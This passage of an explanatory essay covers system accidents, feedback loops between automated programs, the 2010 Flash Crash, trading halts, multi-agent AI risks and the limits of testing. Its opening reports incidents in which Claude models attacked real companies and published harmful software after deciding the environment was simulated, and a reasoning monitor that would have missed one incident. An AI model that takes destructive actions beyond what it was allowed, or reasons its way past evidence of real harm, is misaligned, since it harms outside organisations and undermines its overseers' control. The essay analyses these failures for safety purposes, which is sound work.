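The models then received a good deal of evidence that they were on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing harmful software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated and published the software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the exercise from various points.

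Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system. It showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier history, and they were much more likely to see signs that the system was real. When Anthropic edited the history to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model therefore had information that could have prevented much of the damage but gave it too little weight.

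The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected the incidents. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident of its own, but the search missed the one from January. Anthropic later tried several monitors on the records. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Like the trial of GPT-4o, this monitor was not independent of what it was checking.

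In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour fits what people want. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The Next Web treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem, since one company built all four test environments.

Both the connection and the models' behaviour contributed to the four incidents, but sealing the connection would have been the more dependable remedy. Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, so better behaviour would have reduced the danger but not removed it. Those percentages are hard to apply to real systems because the newer models did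 harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### Reliable organisations and Sagan's answer

These accidents show that parts can combine badly. Perrow goes further and argues that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have system accidents however hard people try to prevent them. If such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he thinks society should abandon the system, shrink it or completely redesign it.

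Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits them with reviving the study of high-risk organisations by observing normal operations. Their cases included US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found expert staff, stable technical processes, close attention to small problems and plenty of redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane.

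The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Rival groups within the military protected their own interests, training was ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents. Sagan also argued that backup devices can do more harm than good.

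However, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident. Leveson and colleagues point out that people could read Sagan's near misses as evidence of either good luck or strong defences. It is hard to tell which from a clean record when such accidents are rare. If one happens every 500 years on average, any given 60 years has an 89 percent chance of passing without one.

### Leveson's objections to both sides

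Dulac and colleagues doubt that the Berkeley researchers defined reliability in a useful way. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. But a dangerous plant could arguably fail in any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, so a plant that had a catastrophe every day would meet this test after its first day.

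A more serious objection is that the Berkeley researchers studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing. If these systems are safe because they have slack, their safety records support Perrow's argument. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether the habits they saw had produced those records. Organisations with poor records might have had many of the same habits.

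These organisations also found it unusually easy to put safety first, because it was a large part of their purpose. Most organisations have another purpose that can conflict with safety. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost, for example, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station.

Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow for classifying whole industries. Two nuclear plants can have very different designs, and engineers usually have some control over how complex and tightly coupled a design is. Cloudflare, for instance, chose to send each new file to every machine within minutes. If coupling is partly a choice, system accidents are not inevitable in an industry just because its work is dangerous.

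Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They argue that Perrow's chart predicts accident rates badly because it puts aircraft in the most dangerous category, though they rarely crash, and manufacturing in a safe one, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. But Perrow puts chemical plants in the dangerous category too. His theory also covers only system accidents, a small share of all accidents, so a high total in another industry does not refute it.

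Dulac and colleagues say that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. That seems unfair, at least to his later article, which recommends making systems more linear and loosely coupled. Leveson would go further and remove hazards altogether where possible, and she has developed a method for finding dangerous interactions at the design stage. The two sides therefore agree on much of what engineers should do, and differ mainly on whether it will be enough for the most dangerous systems.

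### Whether anyone can test the theory

An accident in a complex, tightly coupled system seems to confirm Perrow's theory, but if the system runs safely for decades, a supporter can still say that the accident has not happened yet or that the system must have been loosely coupled after all. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits he may have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If he did, his chart cannot explain those accidents.

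A fair test of the theory would measure a system's complexity and coupling from its design, before anyone looked at its accident record, and would count system accidents separately from ordinary failures. Perrow reports that a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker measured both properties in chemical plants, and that its results supported the theory. So the theory is testable in principle, at least as a claim about which systems have more accidents. The claim that an accident is inevitable is much harder to test, because no accident-free record is long enough to rule out a later accident.

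The three AI cases are poor evidence that such failures are inevitable, since people could have interrupted each chain of events with fairly ordinary precautions. Cloudflare's outage is the closest to Perrow's description, because it spread quickly and baffled the people trying to stop it. The GPT-4o update is the closest to Leveson's, because each change had passed its own tests. The Anthropic incidents fit the theories less well, because one part, Claude, plainly fell short of the company's expectation that it behave well even when other protections fail.

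### Giving people and software a safe way to stop

AI companies would struggle to copy the organisations the Berkeley researchers admired. La Porte described people who knew almost everything technical about their work, and processes that changed little. By contrast, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and nobody fully understands why a language model behaves as it does.

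One practice that might transfer more easily comes from aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the sailor can only move things towards a safe state, and so does not need to understand the wider situation. Holding back a ChatGPT update would have been similar, because users would have kept the old model. OpenAI could have let a few uneasy testers delay the launch with little harm, and it has since promised to block launches over concerns like theirs, even when the metrics look good.

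The same principle applies to software. Cloudflare's traffic software could have kept its previous file when the new one was too large. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but could not, and then broke into outside systems. A working way to quit might have prevented the break-ins.

But stopping can also be dangerous. At busy airports, pilots who called off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues would still let pilots call off landings, but they want airports to change their procedures or runways so that avoiding one collision does not risk another.

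## Automated systems reacting to one another

Cloudflare owned every part of the system that failed in November 2025, so its engineers could eventually trace the fault from the error pages back to a database. When the parts belong to different firms, nobody can see all of them. Two firms' programs may form a feedback loop, in which each program's output becomes the other's input.

### Two pricing programs

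Suppose the kitchen shop sells a saucepan for £40 and has a program that resets the price every day. The shop has excellent reviews, so its program sets the price 25 percent above that of the shop's only rival. The rival wants to be slightly cheaper, so its program sets a price 2 percent below the shop's. Each day's round of changes multiplies the shop's price by 0.98 × 1.25, or 1.225.

| Day | Rival's new price | Shop's new price |
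|---|---|---|
| 1 | £39.20 | £49.00 |
| 2 | £48.02 | £60.03 |
| 3 | £58.82 | £73.53 |
| 10 | £244 | £304 |
| 30 | about £14,100 | about £17,600 |

After n days, the shop's price is £40 × 1.225ⁿ, which grows without limit. Whether prices rise or fall depends only on the product of the two multipliers. If the rival charged 20 percent less than the shop, the product would be exactly 1 and prices would stay the same. If it charged 25 percent less, the product would be below 1, and the shop would be selling saucepans for less than £6 within a month.

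Neither program is faulty. If either firm tested its program against a fixed price from the other, it would get a sensible price. Foreseeing the spiral would require knowing both multipliers, and each firm knows only its own.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how two booksellers' pricing programs drove up the price of an out-of-print textbook on Amazon in 2011. When someone in his laboratory looked for a copy of the book, *The Making of a Fly*, used copies started at $35.54 and two new ones were listed for more than $1.7 million each. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together, these changes multiplied the prices by about 1.268, a rise of roughly 27 percent a day. At that rate, a book priced at $135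 would take about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23.7 million.

Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, which would explain the mark-up. The programs had no check for absurd prices. The spiral ended when somebody noticed, and the first seller's price fell to $106.23.

A simple curb, such as an £80 cap on what the kitchen shop's program could charge, would have stopped the climb on the fourth day, whatever the rival's program did. The shop would not have needed to know that the loop existed. But the cap would have limited the damage without removing the loop, so the saucepan would have stayed at double its original price until a person checked it.

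### The crash of 6 May 2010

The booksellers' programs reacted to each other once a day, and nobody had to buy the book. In financial markets, programs react to one another many times a second and trade with real money. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, an article in the magazine Nautilus, uses Perrow's terms to describe modern markets as both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in roughly four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

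At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already unsteady, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages describing the sale.

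The program used trading volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb. This is probably reasonable on an ordinary day, since a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. But volume counts every trade, including those where fast trading programs pass the same contracts among themselves. The selling program could therefore cause some of the trading that led it to sell more.

A simplified calculation shows when this gets out of control. If each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale, then selling one more contract adds m to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute. If m is 5, each extra contract leads to only 0.45 more, so the extra selling shrinks each minute, and the program ends up selling a little under twice as fast as it would if its own sales did not affect volume. If m is 12, each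 extra contract leads to 1.08 more, and the selling accelerates without limit, as the saucepan's price did.

The target mattered even if m did not reach 12. Over the previous three days, E-mini trading averaged about 99 contracts a second. At that volume, a 9 percent target would have meant selling about 530 contracts a minute, and selling all 75,000 would have taken well over two hours. Instead, the program sold about 35,000 in its first thirteen minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. If it was meeting its target, total volume was about five times the recent average.

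### What the fast traders did

At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, and other buyers absorbed much of the selling. Some firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

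Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, with codes for the accounts on both sides. They compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. The high-frequency traders followed much the same pattern while prices collapsed as on the earlier days, but the slower firms that also make a living by buying from sellers and selling to buyers did not.

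The fast traders were quick to buy when the price was about to rise. On normal days, they made about a third of all purchases at the lowest asking price, but nearly 58 percent of those made just before that price went up. They also avoided holding much for long. Together with the slower intermediaries, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have kept most of what the selling program sold and had to pass it on.

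The fast programs did not malfunction and, on this evidence, reacted as they usually do. They pass contracts on quickly, which is useful when other buyers are waiting. But few buyers were left, so passing contracts on quickly left the market with little capacity to absorb a very large seller's orders.

Prices of individual shares moved the most. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites two of the best-known cases: the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent within three minutes, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

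### Whether the pause ended the fall

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and the safeguard applies when a chain of them would push the E-mini outside its permitted range, then six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The exchange then set a single reopening price by auction. Prices steadied almost at once and were back near their earlier level by about 3:08.

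CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting buyers come back. This is plausible because the pause broke the loop. For five seconds, programs could not respond to one another's trades, but buyers could still submit orders. However, CME Group was judging its own safeguard, and nobody can test whether buyers would have come back without it.

Aldrich and colleagues propose another explanation for the recovery, which they call preliminary. As the crash developed, reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders who had backed away from confusing data might have returned once they knew which prices were old. The labelling began so soon after the pause that timing alone cannot separate the two explanations, and the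 pause may have been needed for the data to recover.

### The dispute over the cause

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted the allegations and had to pay more than $38 million. On the day of the crash, his program accounted for 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini's order book, the list of orders waiting for a match. The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times to keep them away from the current price.

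Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the settlement, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Using millisecond records of every change to the order book, they found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall. They preferred the regulators' first account, in which a large, clumsy sale hit an unsettled market. Sarao's admission in the settlement shows that he distorted the order book, but it is weaker evidence about what made prices collapse several minutes later.

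In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line, which left the large seller relying on buyers in one market. Their account adds to the regulators' version more than it contradicts it.

The dispute over what started the fall matters less than it seems to for choosing curbs, because the five-second pause did not depend on knowing the cause. A ban on spoofing would have dealt only with Sarao, and a price limit in the selling program would have dealt only with the mutual fund.

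### How trading halts work

Stock exchanges have used trading halts for decades and record what happens before and after each one. Halts are therefore the best-measured curb on automated systems, although the measurements are hard to interpret.

US exchanges introduced a market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, after the crash of October 1987. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the version dating from April 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The breaker halted the market once between 1988 and the start of 2020, in October 1997, and then four times in ten days in March 2020.

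The finance professor Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators designed these rules mostly by "intuition and trial and error". They have changed the index and the length of the halts, and have both loosened and tightened the thresholds.

A second set of rules covers individual securities. A month after the 2010 crash, the exchanges introduced simple halts, which they replaced from 2013 with the "limit up-limit down" plan described in an SEC staff paper by Moise and Flaherty (2017). A central system averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 percent either way, nobody can trade below $95. When the lowest offer is $95 and the best bid is lower, a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if buyers take the $95 offers or sellers withdraw them before the time runs out. Otherwise, the share's main exchange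 stops trading in it for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

The 15-second period is meant to separate a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in the share's value, and it seems to work fairly well. Moise and Flaherty found that most of these episodes ended within 15 seconds without a halt. Halts became less common than under the earlier rule for the largest companies' shares and some heavily traded funds, but more common for all other securities. The plan did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, which the paper used as a stand-in for obvious pricing errors.

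### The morning of 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the new rules came on Monday 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower. The regulator counted 1,278 halts in individual securities, according to *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* in InvestmentNews. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Those halts affected 327 products, an average of more than three times each, while about 80 percent of exchange-traded products had none.

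A fund's price should match the value of the shares it holds. Traders keep the two in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When a halt stopped one side of that trade, or a share had not yet opened, traders could not price the fund with confidence or protect themselves against a loss. Many pulled back from trading, and the fund fell further and reached its own limit, so one halt could help cause another.

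The New York Stock Exchange reviewed the morning with help from the consultancy McKinsey. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* that the halts slowed the selling, but that their number and speed kept prices from recovering quickly. The quantity on offer at the best prices in SPY was about 80 percent lower than in July. Many of the firms that normally supply those offers told interviewers that they had wanted to buy more but held back, for reasons that included halts in related securities and fear of a market-wide halt.

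These firms stood to gain from blaming the rules, and the exchange from playing down its slow opening that morning. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found from trading data that a surge in volume and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers both led to halts. This supports part of the firms' story, but it does not show how much of the withdrawal the halts themselves caused.

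The market-wide breaker never tripped because the index it relied on understated the fall. According to the summary of an SEC research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the shares that SPY held fell 8 percent, but the published S&P 500 fell only 5.2 percent. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. If half of an index by value has fallen 8 percent and the other half is still counted at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of only 4 percent.

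The error may have done no harm. SPY had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt might have interrupted the recovery. But a breaker that relies on stale prices in the first minutes of a crash could fail when a halt is needed.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 with a first threshold of 5 percent. It tripped on 4 and 7 January, the two days that Wang, Kim and colleagues study in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. The authorities dropped it within the week.

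One problem was probably the threshold. Vereckey reports Chen's advice that the band should be wider where prices normally move more, as they do in China. If daily price changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent, a 5 percent fall would occur about once in 3.5 million trading days. With a standard deviation of 2 percent, it would occur about once in 160 days. Real markets have far more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the comparison shows why a threshold copied from a calmer market can trigger emergency stops regularly.

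That explains why the breaker might trip often, but hardly twice in four days. The other suspect is the breaker itself.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Suppose the US market is down 6 percent and an investor has to raise cash by the end of the afternoon. Waiting an hour would probably get her a price 0.5 percent better, but a halt that stops her from selling in time would cost her 5 percent. She should sell now if the chance of a halt is above one in eleven. Her sale pushes the price down a little, which makes a halt more likely and may persuade the next investor to sell too, a pattern traders call the magnet effect.

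Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, making prices swing more. If a halt would close both a main market and a smaller one, traders may also move to the smaller one. Prices there then swing more, while the main market becomes calmer but harder to trade in.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller model to compare the same market with and without a breaker. During a halt, investors cannot sell their shares, however bad the news, so they want to hold fewer when it starts. The price has to fall far enough to attract someone willing to hold those shares through the halt. As the market nears the threshold, prices become more volatile, large falls become more likely than large rises, and the chance of a halt grows faster and faster.

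The researchers then measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all rose as the market approached the threshold, as the model predicted. The method's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the handful of days when the breaker tripped. But the market gets close to the breaker only by falling a long way, and falling markets tend to be volatile with or without one. This could also explain the sharper rise near the threshold, though less easily.

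The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, came to the opposite conclusion about the four halts of March 2020. Its researchers found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative afterwards. The association's members operate the halts, so its findings warrant some caution, and four halts in one month are a small sample. Even so, the sample comes from moments when the magnet effect should have been strongest.

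The two findings may be compatible. Some investors may rush to sell while the threshold is still a percentage point or two away, and others may decide in the last minutes that a halt is coming anyway and wait for it. Halts may also differ in how they affect investors who depend on being able to trade. The five-second pause in May 2010 did almost no harm to investors who were unable to trade during it, and hardly anyone could have foreseen it and acted first. A halt that might last all day gives people a much stronger reason to sell before it begins.

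### Curbs that people can see coming

A curb changes behaviour before it takes effect if those it restrains know its threshold and lose something when it is reached. The refund agent's cap of £500 an hour wouldn't have this effect as long as customers didn't know about it. If members of a bargain-hunting forum discovered that refunds run out, they would all claim at the start of the hour, and honest customers who complained later would have to wait. If the shop announced that it would end instant refunds once losses reached £5,000 in a week, people would have more reason to claim immediately as losses approached that limit.

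Hiding the threshold would reduce the rush, but it would also prevent honest users from planning around it. The market evidence suggests softening the effect by making the stop short and the restart orderly, so that being caught by it does little harm. Another option is to trigger the stop by a direct sign of trouble instead of a round number. Chen recommends this for stock markets and told Vereckey that trading showed no obvious sign of dysfunction as the March 2020 halts approached. For the kitchen shop, a sign of trouble might be several refunds for the same parcel.

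Halts on separate but connected systems also need to work together. Wilson and colleagues proposed giving exchanges the same reopening rules, extending a halt until buy and sell orders roughly balance, and studying a market-wide halt that would depend on how many securities had already stopped trading. These measures would keep the halts from interacting as badly as the automated trading systems they restrain.

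### AI agents that meet other AI agents

Researchers applied similar ideas to machine learning before most companies had any agents. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five kinds of failure. Agents can together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect (accidental steering), fail to coordinate, exploit one another's weaknesses, feed one another false or filtered information (input spoofing and filtering), or take over another agent's goals, sometimes by hacking it. Sarao's orders would be an example of input spoofing, since they gave other traders a false picture of supply. In all five, other agents' actions lead an agent that does well in some circumstances to harm its own interests.

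Accidental steering can happen without bad intentions. In Manheim's simplest model, several agents push up the same measure, which is a good guide to what they want only up to a certain threshold. No agent can push it past the threshold alone, but together they can. If the threshold is 10 and four agents each add 3, the total is 12, even though each agent would have passed a test on its own.

Suppose that twenty shops each use an automated agent to check parcels on a courier's website, which can answer 200 requests a minute. On a busy day, each agent makes 12 requests a minute, or 240 in total, so the site refuses 40. A minute later, the agents repeat those 40 requests and make 240 new ones, so the site refuses 80. After ten minutes, it is refusing 400 requests a minute, although no agent is making enough requests to overload it alone.

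A refusal like this was one of the errors that set off unsafe behaviour in Jha and colleagues' meltdown experiments. The researchers produced those errors artificially and studied each agent separately. In real use, agents could cause such errors for one another, and twenty agents might start looking for ways round the same refusal at once.

Manheim thought that designers often treat other agents' behaviour as random noise or ignore it. The mutual fund's program had this flaw, because it did not account for the part of trading volume that was other programs' response to its own sales. Language models are better able to avoid this problem. An agent asked to buy *The Making of a Fly* would probably identify $23 million as an odd price for a textbook, and might even infer that pricing programs had been reacting to one another.

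Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the list of failures and sorts them by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents can cooperate when people don't want them to. Halts help mainly with the first two. If the shop's program and its rival's learned to cooperate in keeping saucepans at £80, the steady price would not trip a circuit breaker.

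### How far the market evidence carries over

The pricing spiral applies most directly to other systems because it depends only on arithmetic. If two systems each multiply the other's output, that output will keep growing whenever the product of their multipliers is above 1, whether they are setting prices, repeating requests or sending complaints and replies. A cap on either system's output will contain the growth. Having a person approve each step would also slow the loop, but it would take too long for fast trading.

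The evidence about halts applies less well to AI agents. All E-mini trades take place on one exchange, which can stop them instantly. AI agents deal with one another through email, websites and payment systems that belong to different companies, and nobody can stop them all at once. Many separate halts on connected securities caused part of the trouble on 24 August 2015, and halts on agents' dealings are likely to resemble those more than the E-mini's five-second pause.

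Markets can also undo more of the damage than the shop can. Moise and Flaherty note that after the 2010 crash, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from their earlier level. The shop can cancel a refund within 24 hours, but it cannot take back an email that another firm's agent has already read.

The magnet effect might be stronger among agents than among investors, or it might not occur at all. A simple program that does not represent a limit cannot rush to act before it takes effect. But an agent that can read the shop's refund policy could work out when the cap is about to apply and rush its remaining payments through, especially if its score depends on finishing. The reward-seeking experiments suggest that training can push models toward this behavior, but they did not test a limit that was about to take effect.

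Similarity between agents is a further concern. The buyers, sellers and intermediaries in May 2010 used different programs with different aims, but if twenty shops rent the same model, their agents may misread the same message in the same way, and all of them may repeat a refused request after the same delay. Network engineers have a simple remedy for simultaneous retries. Each program doubles its wait after every refusal and adds a random amount, so that they do not all retry at once.

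## Why failure modes cannot all be foreseen

Network engineers add a random wait to retries because they have seen programs retry at the same time. A precaution like that requires somebody to foresee the failure or catch it in a test. Nobody can count on doing either for every failure, in large part because there are too many possible cases to consider or test.

### Too many combinations to test

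Suppose the kitchen shop's software has 50 settings, such as the courier, the type of payment card and the refund limit, and each has three possible values. There are 1,225 ways to pick two settings and nine ways to fill in their values, which makes 11,025 pairs of values. There are 529,200 triples and about 7 × 10²³ full combinations. A computer that tested a billion full combinations a second would need about 23 million years to test them all.

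Fortunately, most software faults don't need a complicated combination of conditions to trigger them. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to coincide before a program failed. The count is two for a microwave oven that fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes.

One study examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of values could have found 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures. No failure in the software the study reviewed needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same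 limit for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, call this pattern the interaction rule.

If no failure needs more than six conditions, testing every combination of six values is as good as testing everything. It also takes far fewer runs, because each run covers many combinations at once. One run of the shop's software uses all 50 settings and so covers 1,225 pairs of values. With three possible values per setting, covering all pairs takes at least nine runs, and covering all combinations of six values takes at least 3⁶, or 729. Real test sets repeat some combinations and are several times larger, but a computer can still get through a few thousand runs overnight.

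The rule's weakness is that it describes only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. Of the 342 medical recalls, only 109 had records that were detailed enough to count the conditions. A failure that needed nine conditions would be hard to reproduce, so it would be more likely to be among the other 233.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit the method to inputs with a small set of distinct values, and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events. The shop's refund limit and card types qualify, but a customer's message does not because it has no list of settings. Testers can make a list that covers the message's language, its tone and whether it mentions an injury. But a failure may depend on something missing from it, and testers could complete the list only by foreseeing everything that might cause a failure, which the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

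For a continuous quantity such as weight, testers usually treat similar values as one case. This is risky with language because, as Vinay notes, small changes in wording or order can markedly change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. Each reply also depends on the earlier messages in the conversation. And a model may answer the same message differently on different occasions, so passing a test once proves little.

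### Rare failures in a large deployment

Random sampling avoids the need for a list. Testers can draw conversations like those the system will meet and count the failures. If each conversation has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has an independent probability p of failing on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

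Imagine a chatbot service that handles 1.2 billion conversations a week.

| Test conversations, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 360 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But to lower the limit to one failure a week, the company would need as many clean tests as its service has conversations in three weeks. The kitchen shop handles only about 1,000 claims a week, so 100,000 clean tests would limit it to about three failures in two years.

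The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 100,000 conversations are really 1,000 stories, each told in 100 slightly different ways. If all versions of a story pass or fail together, the conversations amount to only 1,000 independent tests, and the limit rises from 36,000 failures a week to 3.6 million.

Two papers from 1993 made the original argument about aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, which would take more than 1.1 million years with one test machine, or 114 years with 10,000.

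Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t hours without failing should give it a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s hours. The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of getting through the next 9,000 is only 10 percent.

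Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a record of success with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence helps less than people hope. If a company has built ten systems by the same method and all ten met their targets, a similar formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own, which is far too low for an aircraft.

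According to data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. The owner of one machine could ignore such a fault. But if a chatbot's five-minute conversations add up to more than 11,000 years of running every week, the same fault would cause an error about twice a week.

AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run huge numbers of test conversations at once. At a penny each, 3.6 billion would cost £36 million, which a large company could afford. But a person or program has to judge the answers, and if a grading program wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, people would have 360,000 false alarms to read. If it missed the failure being tested for, a clean result would not show that the failure was absent. Looking back at their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood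 and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and wrote that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results then matter more. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all systems. How dependable a system can be shown to be depends on the system and on the evidence available.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

A clean test is unusual. More often a company has a log of incidents and wants to know how much is missing from it. Suppose the shop has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them by kind, and 30 of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of incidents:

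30 / 200 = 15 percent

This works because each incident in the log can be compared with the other 199 as if it had happened last. It would have been new only if no other incident was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. If the next incident is typical of those in the log, its chance of being new should also be about 15%. The method doesn't need a list of possible failures, but it doesn't predict what the new failure will be or how much harm it will do.

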